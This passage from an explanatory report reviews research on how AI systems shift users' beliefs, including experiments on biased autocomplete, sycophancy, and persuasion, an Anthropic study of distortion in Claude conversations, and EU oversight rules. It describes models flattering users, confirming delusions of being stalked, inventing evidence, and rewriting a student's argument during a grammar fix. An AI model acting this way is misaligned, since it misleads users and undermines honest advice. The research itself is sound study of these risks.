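A model can also change how persuasive an answer is without changing which side it takes. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested how the detail and confidence of AI responses affected the beliefs of 304 Americans. Participants judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions on a scale from 0% to 100%, read an AI response to each and judged it again. The responses to factual claims were always correct. Half of the responses to opinions supported the participant's view and half opposed it.

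Responses with little detail had one source and one key fact, while detailed ones had at least two sources, two key facts and two statistics. Unconfident responses included phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "might", confident ones used words such as "undoubtedly", and neutral ones used neither kind of wording.

Participants moved an average of 10.6 points towards the AI's position after unconfident responses, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after confident ones. People were also more likely to change sides after neutral responses than after unconfident ones, but they were not more likely to do so after confident ones. In the statistical model, detailed responses moved people about 3.7 points further than brief ones. All these differences were larger when people started with a weak opinion.

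Some of this influence was reasonable. A second source or a relevant statistic can be a further reason to believe a claim, so people should sometimes change their beliefs more after a detailed answer. But Wu and colleagues varied the tone of answers without changing their content, so an answer with "might" in it was just as likely to be correct as one without, and the 5-point gap between unconfident and neutral responses did not reflect a difference in reliability. Participants could not know this, and it is sensible to treat "I'm not sure" as a warning from people and from any AI system that is more likely to be wrong when it expresses doubt.

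The AI's factual responses were always correct, so greater influence always made people more accurate, and the share of factual claims they judged correctly rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a neutral tone or more detail would also make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues also excluded ten people who got fewer than half of the factual claims right, and these may have included some of those who resisted the AI most. Participants misread which side the AI was on in 9.8% of cases, and this mistake explains many of their shifts away from its position.

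### Responding to the quality of reasons

People are supposed to change their minds when they hear good reasons. Someone whom no argument could persuade would be protected from deceptive AI, but she would also never correct a mistake. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, the same method made some people more inclined to believe conspiracy theories and made others doubt them. It would be inconsistent to call the conversation manipulation in one case and education in the other just because of what people ended up believing.

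The objection is right that an argument's influence is not spurious in itself, but it is spurious when people would have changed their minds just as much if the reasons had been worse. Suppose a customer buys a boiler because an engineer explains that it will halve her gas bill. If she would have been equally convinced by hearing that the boiler is made in Sweden, the explanation did not justify her decision, even if the boiler is excellent. Similarly, a person can give up a false conspiracy theory without good grounds, since the model in the first two experiments was also free to invent evidence against a theory.

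Whether people respond to the quality of reasons depends partly on what they can check. They can judge from the text alone whether an argument supports its conclusion. Invalid explanations had a weaker effect on Danry's participants, which suggests that some of them did so. People seem much worse at judging whether an argument's claims are true. In Costello and colleagues' first two experiments, the claims made for conspiracy theories were less accurate than those made against them, but changed people's beliefs about as much. Participants in the first experiment also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger (4.11 on a five-point scale, against 3.84). Landes and colleagues similarly found that everyday moral advice was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none.

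The third conspiracy experiment is evidence that the quality of an argument affects how much it persuades people. When the model had to be truthful, arguments against a theory shifted belief about 3 points more than arguments for it, even after the researchers left out theories that the model would not promote. This is probably because a poorly supported theory has fewer good facts in its favour, and people noticed the weaker case. When the model could invent facts, it could make a weak case look strong, so judging arguments by how strong they seemed no longer protected people from false claims.

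Participants who believed an invented laboratory report were not necessarily careless, though it still influenced them without good grounds. They had less excuse for ignoring what the conversation left out. Even without checking any facts, a listener can notice that a model is giving only one side of a disputed question and may be leaving out facts that support the other.

None of these experiments varied only the quality of the reasons. Costello and colleagues' instruction to be truthful changed the model's arguments in several ways at once, and Danry and colleagues compared valid and invalid explanations across different headlines. A better test would give people strong or weak evidence for the same side of the same question, in equally fluent language, and let half of them look up the facts. If strong evidence shifted people's beliefs more than weak evidence only when they could look up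 the facts, the problem would mainly be what they were able to verify. If looking things up made no difference, the problem would be how they reason.

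## Biased writing suggestions and the writer's own opinions

In the last section's experiments, people who believed false headlines or conspiracy theories had read an AI system's arguments. Autocomplete instead suggests the next words of a text that the user is already writing. For example, a parent answering a school's survey types "I think homework" and autocomplete suggests "puts too much pressure on children". If she accepts the suggestion, the opinion becomes part of her answer, and she may come to hold it.

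### An experiment on social media

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote without help. The other two groups saw suggestions from the language model GPT-3, which the researchers had instructed to argue for social media in one group and against it in the other.

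The suggestions roughly doubled the odds that a sentence argued for the assistant's side. In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The average answer differed from the control group's by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. With a difference of 0.22, a random person from the favourable group would be more positive than one from the control group about 56% of the time. The essays shifted more than the opinions did, by about 0.5 standard deviations, so people did not adopt everything they had written.

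The researchers asked participants about their earlier opinion only after the task, when the suggestions had already influenced how they remembered or reported it. The study also had no group that read the assistant's arguments without writing alongside it, so the arguments alone might have caused the whole shift.

### Two experiments with more controls

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues addressed both gaps in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), which reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. The experiment compared three groups:

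- The control group wrote without help.
- The autocomplete group saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all designed to favour testing, and could accept them with the tab key.
- The list group read the AI's arguments for testing before they started, then wrote without autocomplete.

Everyone then rated their opinion from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes") in a survey that also asked about unrelated issues to hide its purpose. Dolan reports that opinions in the autocomplete group were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those in the control group, or about 12% of the scale's four-point range. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* also reports a shift of almost half a point. Autocomplete shifted opinions more than the list did.

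About 30% of participants accepted none of the suggested words, but their opinions shifted too. They had chosen to reject the suggestions, so they were not a random sample. In Jakesch's experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If that also happened here, those who accepted nothing were probably less favourable to testing from the start, and comparing them with the whole control group would understate how far they moved.

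In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. When one participant typed "In my view", the assistant suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because the US Constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment.

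Participants moved from their earlier opinion towards the assistant's side. The control group did not, so writing about the topic cannot explain the shift by itself.

### Why warnings may have failed

According to Science News, roughly three-quarters of people who used the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". That phrase combines two judgments, so someone who found the suggestions reasonable but one-sided had no accurate way to answer. Most participants also denied that the assistant had influenced them. Many may have been right, since the average would shift by half a point if a quarter of participants moved two points and the rest did not move.

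In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that this surprised the team, because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation.

Press accounts differ on what the warning was about. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* describes a warning about misinformation, but also quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, saying they told people the AI was biased. Science News compares the warning to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The difference matters because a warning about false claims gives a writer no reason to doubt arguments that are true but one-sided.

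Even a clear warning that the assistant was biased does not give the writer the arguments it left out. Someone who learns after writing her essay that the assistant favoured testing may still remember five arguments for testing and none against. In Costello's conspiracy experiments, the correction that more than reversed the effect rebutted the specific false claims each person had heard.

### How writing could change an opinion

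People may adopt a view after writing it down, and psychologists have two main explanations for this. According to *cognitive dissonance* theory, a writer is uncomfortable that her essay is more favourable to testing than she is, so she changes her opinion to match. According to *self-perception theory*, a writer without a firm opinion infers it from what she has written. An essay is normally good evidence of its writer's opinion, but much weaker evidence if software suggested half the sentences.

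Another explanation, *biased scanning*, is that the suggestions bring certain considerations to mind. A writer who has just seen several benefits of testing will think of them first when she gives her opinion in a survey, even if she already knew them all.

Autocomplete predicts likely words, so writers may also take its suggestions as a sign of what most people think, or assume that the assistant knows the subject. In Jakesch's experiment, 84% of people whose opinion matched the suggestions called the assistant knowledgeable. Only 15% of those who disagreed with the suggestions said it was not knowledgeable.

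Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism, but their results make some explanations less likely. Participants who were warned that the suggestions were biased shifted their opinions as much as the others. This is evidence against the idea that people took the suggestions as a sign of what others think, because a writer who knows the suggestions are biased has less reason to read them that way.

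The weaker effect of the list suggests that reading the arguments does not explain the whole shift. However, people read the list before writing, while the suggestions kept appearing as they wrote. In Jakesch's experiment, suggestions were on screen for about 110 of the 250 seconds people spent writing. Autocomplete may therefore have had a larger effect partly because people saw the arguments for longer and closer in time to the survey.

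Opinions shifted even among people who accepted no suggestions, so the shift does not depend on copying the assistant's words. But these people may have made the same points in their own words. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, looked for this in 1,291 writing sessions from Jakesch's experiment. The odds that participants wrote about a topic, such as addiction, in their own words were 1.65 times as high if they had seen at least one suggestion on it.

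Some of this association may run the other way, because the suggestions continued whatever a person had typed. Someone already writing about addiction was more likely to see a suggestion about it. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is not strictly causal. Comparing the groups gives better evidence, because people were assigned to an assistant at random. Those with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, which were also common topics in its suggestions.

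Bhat and colleagues also interviewed 19 people who watched replays of their own writing sessions. One said he would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the suggestions. Others disagreed with a suggestion and wrote a rebuttal, so the suggestion still influenced what they wrote about. Most felt in control because they could reject or edit anything, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant offered.

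The experiments cannot separate cognitive dissonance, self-perception and biased scanning, because anyone who writes in favour of a view also has reasons for it in mind. Researchers could test biased scanning on its own by asking some participants to check the grammar of each suggestion without writing an essay. If their opinions shifted as much as the writers' did, writing would not be necessary for the shift.

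### Whether the new opinions had good grounds

Some of the shift may have been reasonable, since someone who had never considered the constitutional argument against the death penalty could have good grounds for changing her mind after reading it. But the assistant would have produced arguments for its side however weak the case was, so the number it offered was not evidence of which side had more.

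The larger effect of autocomplete compared with the list is harder to justify. Both groups saw AI arguments for the same side, and placing an argument inside a sentence someone is writing does not make it stronger.

A single rating from 1 to 5 also cannot show whether people changed their factual beliefs about an issue, their priorities or both.

### The slant of ordinary writing tools

The researchers deliberately made their assistants one-sided. In Jakesch's experiment, 86% of complete suggested sentences supported the intended view. Ordinary tools are unlikely to favour one view this consistently, but they are not neutral either. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models differ in the ideological framing of their answers to everyday political questions. A model's average position can also be a poor guide to its position on a particular issue.

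In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 UK adults to write paragraphs giving their political opinions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote its own version from the person's rating, notes or full paragraph, and the person could edit it. People made no edits in 77% of cases and preferred the AI version to their own in 63%.

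Other people then read the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written some of them. On scales from 0 to 100, they judged the writers of the AI versions 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. The models tended to make each writer's position seem stronger, rather than pushing everyone towards one side. If writers adopt the views in these paragraphs, opinions on both sides could become more extreme. The study measured only how readers saw the writers, not whether the writers' own opinions changed.

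Warnings did not help here either. In a follow-up with 669 writers, some saw a notice that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The notice had no reliable effect on how often they edited the AI version or preferred it to their own version.

AI help can also make writing more neutral. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a language model. Extensive use was associated with nearly 70% more essays that took no side. But participants chose how much to use the model, and heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

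A model can change a writer's argument even when asked to correct only the grammar. In one of Abdulhai and colleagues' examples, a student had written that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, and the model changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. If the student missed the change, she would submit an argument she had not made, whether or not her own opinion changed.

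### From an opinion to a decision

People who change their rating of an issue do not always change their decision. A voter who moves from 5 to 4 on the death penalty still supports it, while one who moves from 3 to 4 may vote differently. Voters also usually hear from the other side before an election. Naaman told Science News that changing 20,000 people's votes in Pennsylvania could flip an election, but the experiments did not test whether the new opinions would affect anyone's vote.

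*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) provides more direct evidence about choices. Participants who interacted with a liberal or conservative language model changed their decisions as well as their opinions, even if they had started on the opposite side. However, they had less reason to seek other opinions in the experiment than they would before a real vote.

The risk may be greater when people write before they decide. For example, a manager might write an employee's annual review with autocomplete and then use the review to set her pay. If many of the suggestions are about missed deadlines, he may give the deadlines more weight than he otherwise would. The review also remains on file, so it could affect later decisions even after his opinion has shifted back.

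Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects. Evidence from chatbot conversations suggests that some influence fades quickly. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 US adults to write advice on three personal dilemmas and measured their values after each one. For the second dilemma, some participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a control group read fixed AI-generated considerations. The researchers had told the chatbots not to recommend a decision or promote any values.

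People who had talked to a chatbot gave more priority to personal interests, and less to their relations with others, than the control group did. The difference was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. It had almost disappeared after the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI.

The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot designed to change moral judgments still had an effect two weeks later. Biased autocomplete also has a deliberate aim, but it never openly argues with the user. People who write with the same assistant every day may also see new suggestions before the influence of earlier ones has faded.

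## Distorted facts and value judgments in real conversations with an assistant

In the writing experiments, researchers chose the topic and the side the assistant took. In ordinary use, people bring their own questions and nobody has told the assistant which opinion to promote, so the experiments cannot show how often people come away with false beliefs or with priorities that are not their own. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude.

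### A forest and a development project

Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a local development project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could mislead her in three ways:

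- She comes to believe that the site is degraded scrubland, when it is a forest with endangered species.
- She knows what the forest contains and thinks it matters, but during the conversation she slides into the view that economic needs should override environmental protection.
- She knows the facts and wants to protect the forest, but she is short of time and asks the assistant to write her public comment. The comment does not reflect her position.

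The scrubland mistake is a false factual belief, and the slide towards economic needs is a change of priorities. The public comment can misrepresent her views without changing them. Sharma and colleagues judge values by the person's own deeper principles, which is close to the standard of considered values for private choices.

These categories do not match spurious influence exactly. A user's false belief counts as a distortion even if she had good reason to trust the assistant, while a true belief that she accepted for a bad reason does not.

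### How a classifier rated the conversations

The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, no person read them. A small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and kept 110,233 (about 7%). A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each conversation's potential to distort beliefs, value judgments and actions as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe". For beliefs, leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected was mild, while confirming a user's delusion about a government plot was severe. The model also wrote summaries, which software grouped so the researchers could read about common patterns.

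To check Opus 4.5's ratings, a person rated 50 English conversations that users had submitted as feedback. Each conversation received seven ratings, because the researchers also measured four risk factors, such as emotional attachment to the AI. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating as the person in 74% of the 350 cases and was within one level in 96%. In a separate check, the first filter discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus 4.5 would have rated moderate or severe.

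Agreement within one level offers limited reassurance, because Opus 4.5 may still rate as severe a conversation that a person would call moderate. The check was also too small to confirm the rate of a rare event. If Opus 4.5 wrongly rated as severe one in 200 of the conversations that passed the filter, it would produce about 550 false alarms, and a test on 50 conversations could easily miss that error rate. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are not precise estimates.

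### How common the problem was

About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs about reality. Severe potential to distort value judgments was rarer, as was severe potential to distort actions, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000.

Sharma and colleagues apply these rates to a hypothetical assistant with 100 million conversations a day. At 0.076%, about 76,000 conversations a day would carry a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. In the actual sample, 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations, so the 550 false alarms in the example above would make up nearly half of them.

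The rates differed greatly by subject. Counting both moderate and severe ratings, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had the potential for some kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. The overall average is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who mostly asks about relationships.

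When the assistant risked distorting a belief, it usually confirmed what the user already suspected and rarely invented anything. Most often, the belief was about what another person thought or felt. In some severe cases, the assistant confirmed users' beliefs that family members or intelligence agencies were stalking them. When it risked distorting a value judgment, it often judged someone's character, for example by calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". In many of the conversations where it risked distorting users' actions, it wrote complete messages to a romantic interest, which users seemed to send unchanged. Users typically asked for these confirmations, judgments and messages, and seldom objected to them.

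### Potential and actual changes of belief

A high rating does not mean that anyone's mind changed. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a visit to the doctor. A doctor controls what treatment a patient can get and much of what he understands about his illness, so she could mislead him, but she may never do so.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual distortion, such as a user thanking the assistant for opening his eyes to a conspiracy, or regretting a message the assistant had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. At 100 million conversations a day, those rates would mean 48,000 and 18,000 conversations daily. They found no distorted value judgments, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because they had found no clear example to test their classifier on.

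Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because people may not notice they were misled, or may not return to say so. But the rates could overstate the assistant's influence. A single conversation seldom reveals what someone believed beforehand, and a man who thanks the assistant for confirming a plot against him may already have been certain of it. The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show what he would have believed after talking to a friend or searching the web.

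Sharma and McCain, two of the four authors, list Anthropic as their affiliation. The company has an interest in low rates, although several of the findings are unflattering to it. The researchers published their classification prompts, but outsiders cannot check the ratings against the conversations. The classifier was a Claude model that mostly rated other Claude models, so it may overlook false claims that Claude models tend to accept.

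### An apparent rise during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so to look further back, the researchers sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June, but stayed below 10%.

The timing roughly matches the release of the models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the rise took several months, which new models alone would not easily explain. People also talked more about high-risk subjects such as relationships, but the rate rose within those subjects too. Users may have become more willing to reveal personal problems.

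The mix of people who send feedback may also have changed. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 50 with a risk of distortion and 500 complaints about faulty code. If better models reduce the complaints to 100, the total falls to 600 and the risky share rises from 5% to 8.3%, even though the number of risky conversations stays the same. Sharma and colleagues could not tell which of these explanations was right.

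### Sycophantic advice in personal conflicts

Much of the distortion in these conversations involved *sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate. Randomised experiments can test whether this agreement changes people's minds.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common sycophancy is. Across 11 language models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

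The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. Everyone then rated how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table gives the average difference between the sycophantic and non-sycophantic groups on scales from 1 to 7.

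| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, human or AI label | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person, and 75% of those given non-sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given sycophantic advice. Neither a warm tone nor telling participants that the reply came from a human changed the effect on their judgments, although they trusted humans more.

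Participants rated the sycophantic AI 6% to 9% higher for trust and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Some called it "objective" or "fair". The effect on judgments was stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective.

In the live chat, the researchers decided at random whether the AI would approve or disapprove, so its verdict was not evidence of who had been right. That makes the one-point difference between the groups hard to justify. Some of the reasons the AI gave may have been worth considering, but sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. The people who became most sure of themselves had therefore often heard less of the relevant information.

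The experiments had no neutral group, so they cannot show how much of the gap came from approval and how much from disapproval. Disapproval might have made participants less sure of themselves while approval had no effect. Cheng and colleagues say they left out neutral replies because people often took them as approval. In their 2025 preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues say they chose ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts for the live chat, partly so that people's beliefs could change. The effect may be smaller in a bitter dispute where both sides have made up their minds. The ratings measured participants' intentions immediately after the advice, not whether anyone repaired a friendship.

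### Sycophantic advice compared with no advice

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared AI advice with no advice. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without help or after chatting with an AI. The AI was either an ordinary one or one that the researchers had instructed to be more sycophantic.

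The ordinary AI offered 63% more arguments for the user's first leaning than against it, yet it pulled people away from their first leanings. The gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than without AI. On questions with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that AI would drive choices further apart.

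The more sycophantic AI reduced the gap less than the ordinary AI did, and its effect was not reliably different from having no chat. Sycophancy therefore influenced choices, but the ordinary AI's useful information outweighed that influence.

These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, because the two studies made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that comparing a sycophantic AI with a critical one cannot show whether people would be better off without AI. The tasks also differed, since people have more reason to want approval when judging their own conduct in a quarrel than when dividing money with a stranger. And where there is no correct answer, moving away from a first leaning is not always an improvement. For example, someone inclined to be generous may talk herself into giving less. Participants felt surer that they had chosen well after using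 the AI, but this is weak evidence that they had, since the flattered participants in Cheng and colleagues' study felt surer too.

The evidence on political opinions is mixed. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which standard models did not change attitudes on four divisive issues, while deliberately sycophantic or critical models sometimes did. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. One version put accuracy first, one had no special instructions, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. People changed their opinions about equally often with all four, but those who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence than those who talked to the one without special instructions. With about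 50 people per version, the study could have missed a moderate effect on opinions.

### How much a flatterer's agreement is worth

Bayes' rule helps explain how a sycophantic AI can be both misleading and useful. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that she was right in a quarrel. She asks an AI that agrees with 90% of users who are right and 60% of users who are wrong:

chance she was right if the AI agrees = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.60

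chance she was right if the AI disagrees = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.20

The AI's agreement should raise her confidence by only 10 percentage points, while its disagreement should lower it by 30. An objection from an AI that usually agrees deserves attention. If she thinks the AI is impartial, she will overestimate the value of its agreement.

Asking again makes this mistake worse. In some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed, users with grandiose beliefs treated each new confirmation as independent evidence. But if an assistant confirms everything, its repeated confirmations add no evidence.

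Sycophancy can also mislead through true statements, like the paltering in the conspiracy experiments. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes sycophancy as a bias in the selection of evidence, which can "manufacture certainty where there should be doubt". Suppose someone is trying to work out a rule for sequences of three numbers. The rule is "any rising numbers", but she guesses "rising even numbers". If the AI picks only examples that fit her guess, such as 2, 4, 6 and 10, 12, 20, she will grow more confident and never see 3, 5, 9, which would prove her wrong. Every example is true, and her reasoning would be sound if the examples were a fair sample. In the paper's experiment, people who saw random sequences that fitted the true rule came across numbers they did not expect, while people who used the sycophantic AI did not.

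### How training on approval can produce sycophancy

Developers train a language model on a huge collection of text, then adjust it to give answers that people like. In one common method, people compare answers and say which they prefer. The developers train a second model, called a *preference model*, to predict these choices, and adjust the assistant so that its answers get high scores from the preference model.

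This process can produce flattery even if nobody wants it. Suppose a user shares a poem, and one answer praises it while another points out a weak verse. If raters choose the praise slightly more often than it deserves, the preference model learns to score praise too highly, and the assistant learns to give more of it. The raters' approval is meant to measure the answer's quality, but it also reflects how the answer made them feel.

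Users gave Claude a larger share of thumbs up than average in conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, even where they seemed to have accepted false beliefs. Approval was well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values, often with regret. People who accept a false belief don't notice the mistake, so they have no reason to complain about it. However, users rated whole conversations, so they may have liked something other than the risky part.

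Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model. They generated 360 artificial conversations in which an assistant might confirm a false belief or take over a decision, and collected 32 possible answers to each. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest barely changed the share of problematic answers.

Other evidence suggests that people do not want unlimited flattery. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions, Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. Participants still found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate either sycophantic version above the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic AI less useful and less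 enjoyable than the ordinary one.

Training on approval may therefore keep assistants about as agreeable as they are now without making them steadily more agreeable. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the first replies of 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy. This does not rule out a rise in sycophancy in Claude conversations during 2025, since replies to a fixed set of questions may differ from long exchanges about someone's life.

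### Belief offloading

Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, consider what may happen when people rely on AI for their beliefs over a longer period. Psychologists use the term *cognitive offloading* for reducing mental effort with the help of the body or the outside world, for example by storing passwords on a computer. In *belief offloading*, a person relies on something external, such as an AI system, to form, keep or revise a belief. Guingrich and colleagues set three conditions:

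1. The person adopts the belief at least partly because of the AI's output.
2. She reasons from the belief or acts on it.
3. The belief lasts and continues to guide what she thinks and does.

Guingrich and colleagues give the example of a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, an upmarket British supermarket. She keeps shopping there and gradually comes to see herself as part of a "posh" group, although her own values might have led her to the cheaper chain Aldi. They contrast this with asking for a nearby shop with good prices and quality products. Someone who asks that has already decided what matters to her, and they treat the request as ordinary cognitive offloading.

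The newcomer in the example may simply have formed a habit, without changing a belief. The definition formally requires all three conditions, but Guingrich and colleagues add that offloading comes in degrees and that the first two may be enough. They do not measure how often offloading happens. Their more distinctive concern is that a change to a central belief can spread to others connected to it. Millions of people also use the same few models, so an update to one of them could shift many people's beliefs in the same direction.

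None of the three conditions depends on whether the AI was right or whether the person had reason to trust it, so belief offloading includes much sensible behaviour. People know their own date of birth only because others told them, and a patient who accepts a doctor's reading of a blood test is usually wise to do so. Sharma and colleagues agree that deferring to someone is not a problem in itself, and say that a person who uses satellite navigation has lost nothing important by forgetting how to steer by the stars. The improved accuracy in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is evidence that taking AI advice can be better than relying on oneself.

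This defence depends on the adviser being reliable on the question at hand, and on its answers following the facts and not the user's wishes. A chatbot might meet both requirements for a question about tax but neither for a quarrel, where it is given one side of the story and seldom gets feedback on who was right. Naveed and Fain tested, among other things, whether a model given the same conflict from each side tells both people that they are not at fault. A model that does so is a poor judge of quarrels, even if its medical answers are accurate. Following personal advice from AI may also bring little benefit. In a randomised trial by Luettgau and colleagues, cited by Sharma and colleagues, people readily followed such advice but had no detectable lasting gain in well-being.

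An adviser cannot build up a record of correct answers about priorities in the same way, but a person can still let someone else decide without giving up her values. In one of the artificial conversations, a parent has turned off the television after the agreed hour, a three-year-old is screaming, and the parent asks whether to give in. Two possible answers both recommend keeping the television off. Sharma and colleagues' grader classed one as disempowering because it gave direct orders, and accepted the other, which added that the parent knows the child best. The preference model scored the direct answer higher. A parent who set the limit, still believes in it and wants help keeping to it may reasonably prefer that answer too.

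## Human oversight rules and methods that make people think first

When officials use AI to make decisions about other people, many laws require a human to make the final decision, in the hope that they will correct the AI's mistakes. But someone whose beliefs or priorities have already shifted towards the AI's output is badly placed to correct it. Researchers have therefore tested interfaces that make people think for themselves before they accept the AI's answer.

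### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places many of its duties on *high-risk* systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under the rule on human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to:

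- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely on output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

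Article 14 requires providers to make it possible for overseers to be aware of automation bias, but it does not require evidence that overseers resist it. A provider might try to comply with a notice telling users not to rely on the system too much, although warnings failed to protect people who wrote with biased autocomplete. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a clerk with five minutes per case may know about automation bias but have no time to check the output. *EU AI Act human oversight* notes that Article 26(2) also makes the organisation that uses the system responsible for overseers' competence, training, authority and support.

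These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because technical standards were late.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for the listed high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

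Other systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could therefore keep using a credit-scoring system released in 2026 without meeting Article 14. For AI in some regulated products, the Commission can limit the oversight duties where product safety law protects people at least as well.

The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14, but it loosened a related duty on AI literacy. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to support that knowledge, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

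### The ban on manipulation

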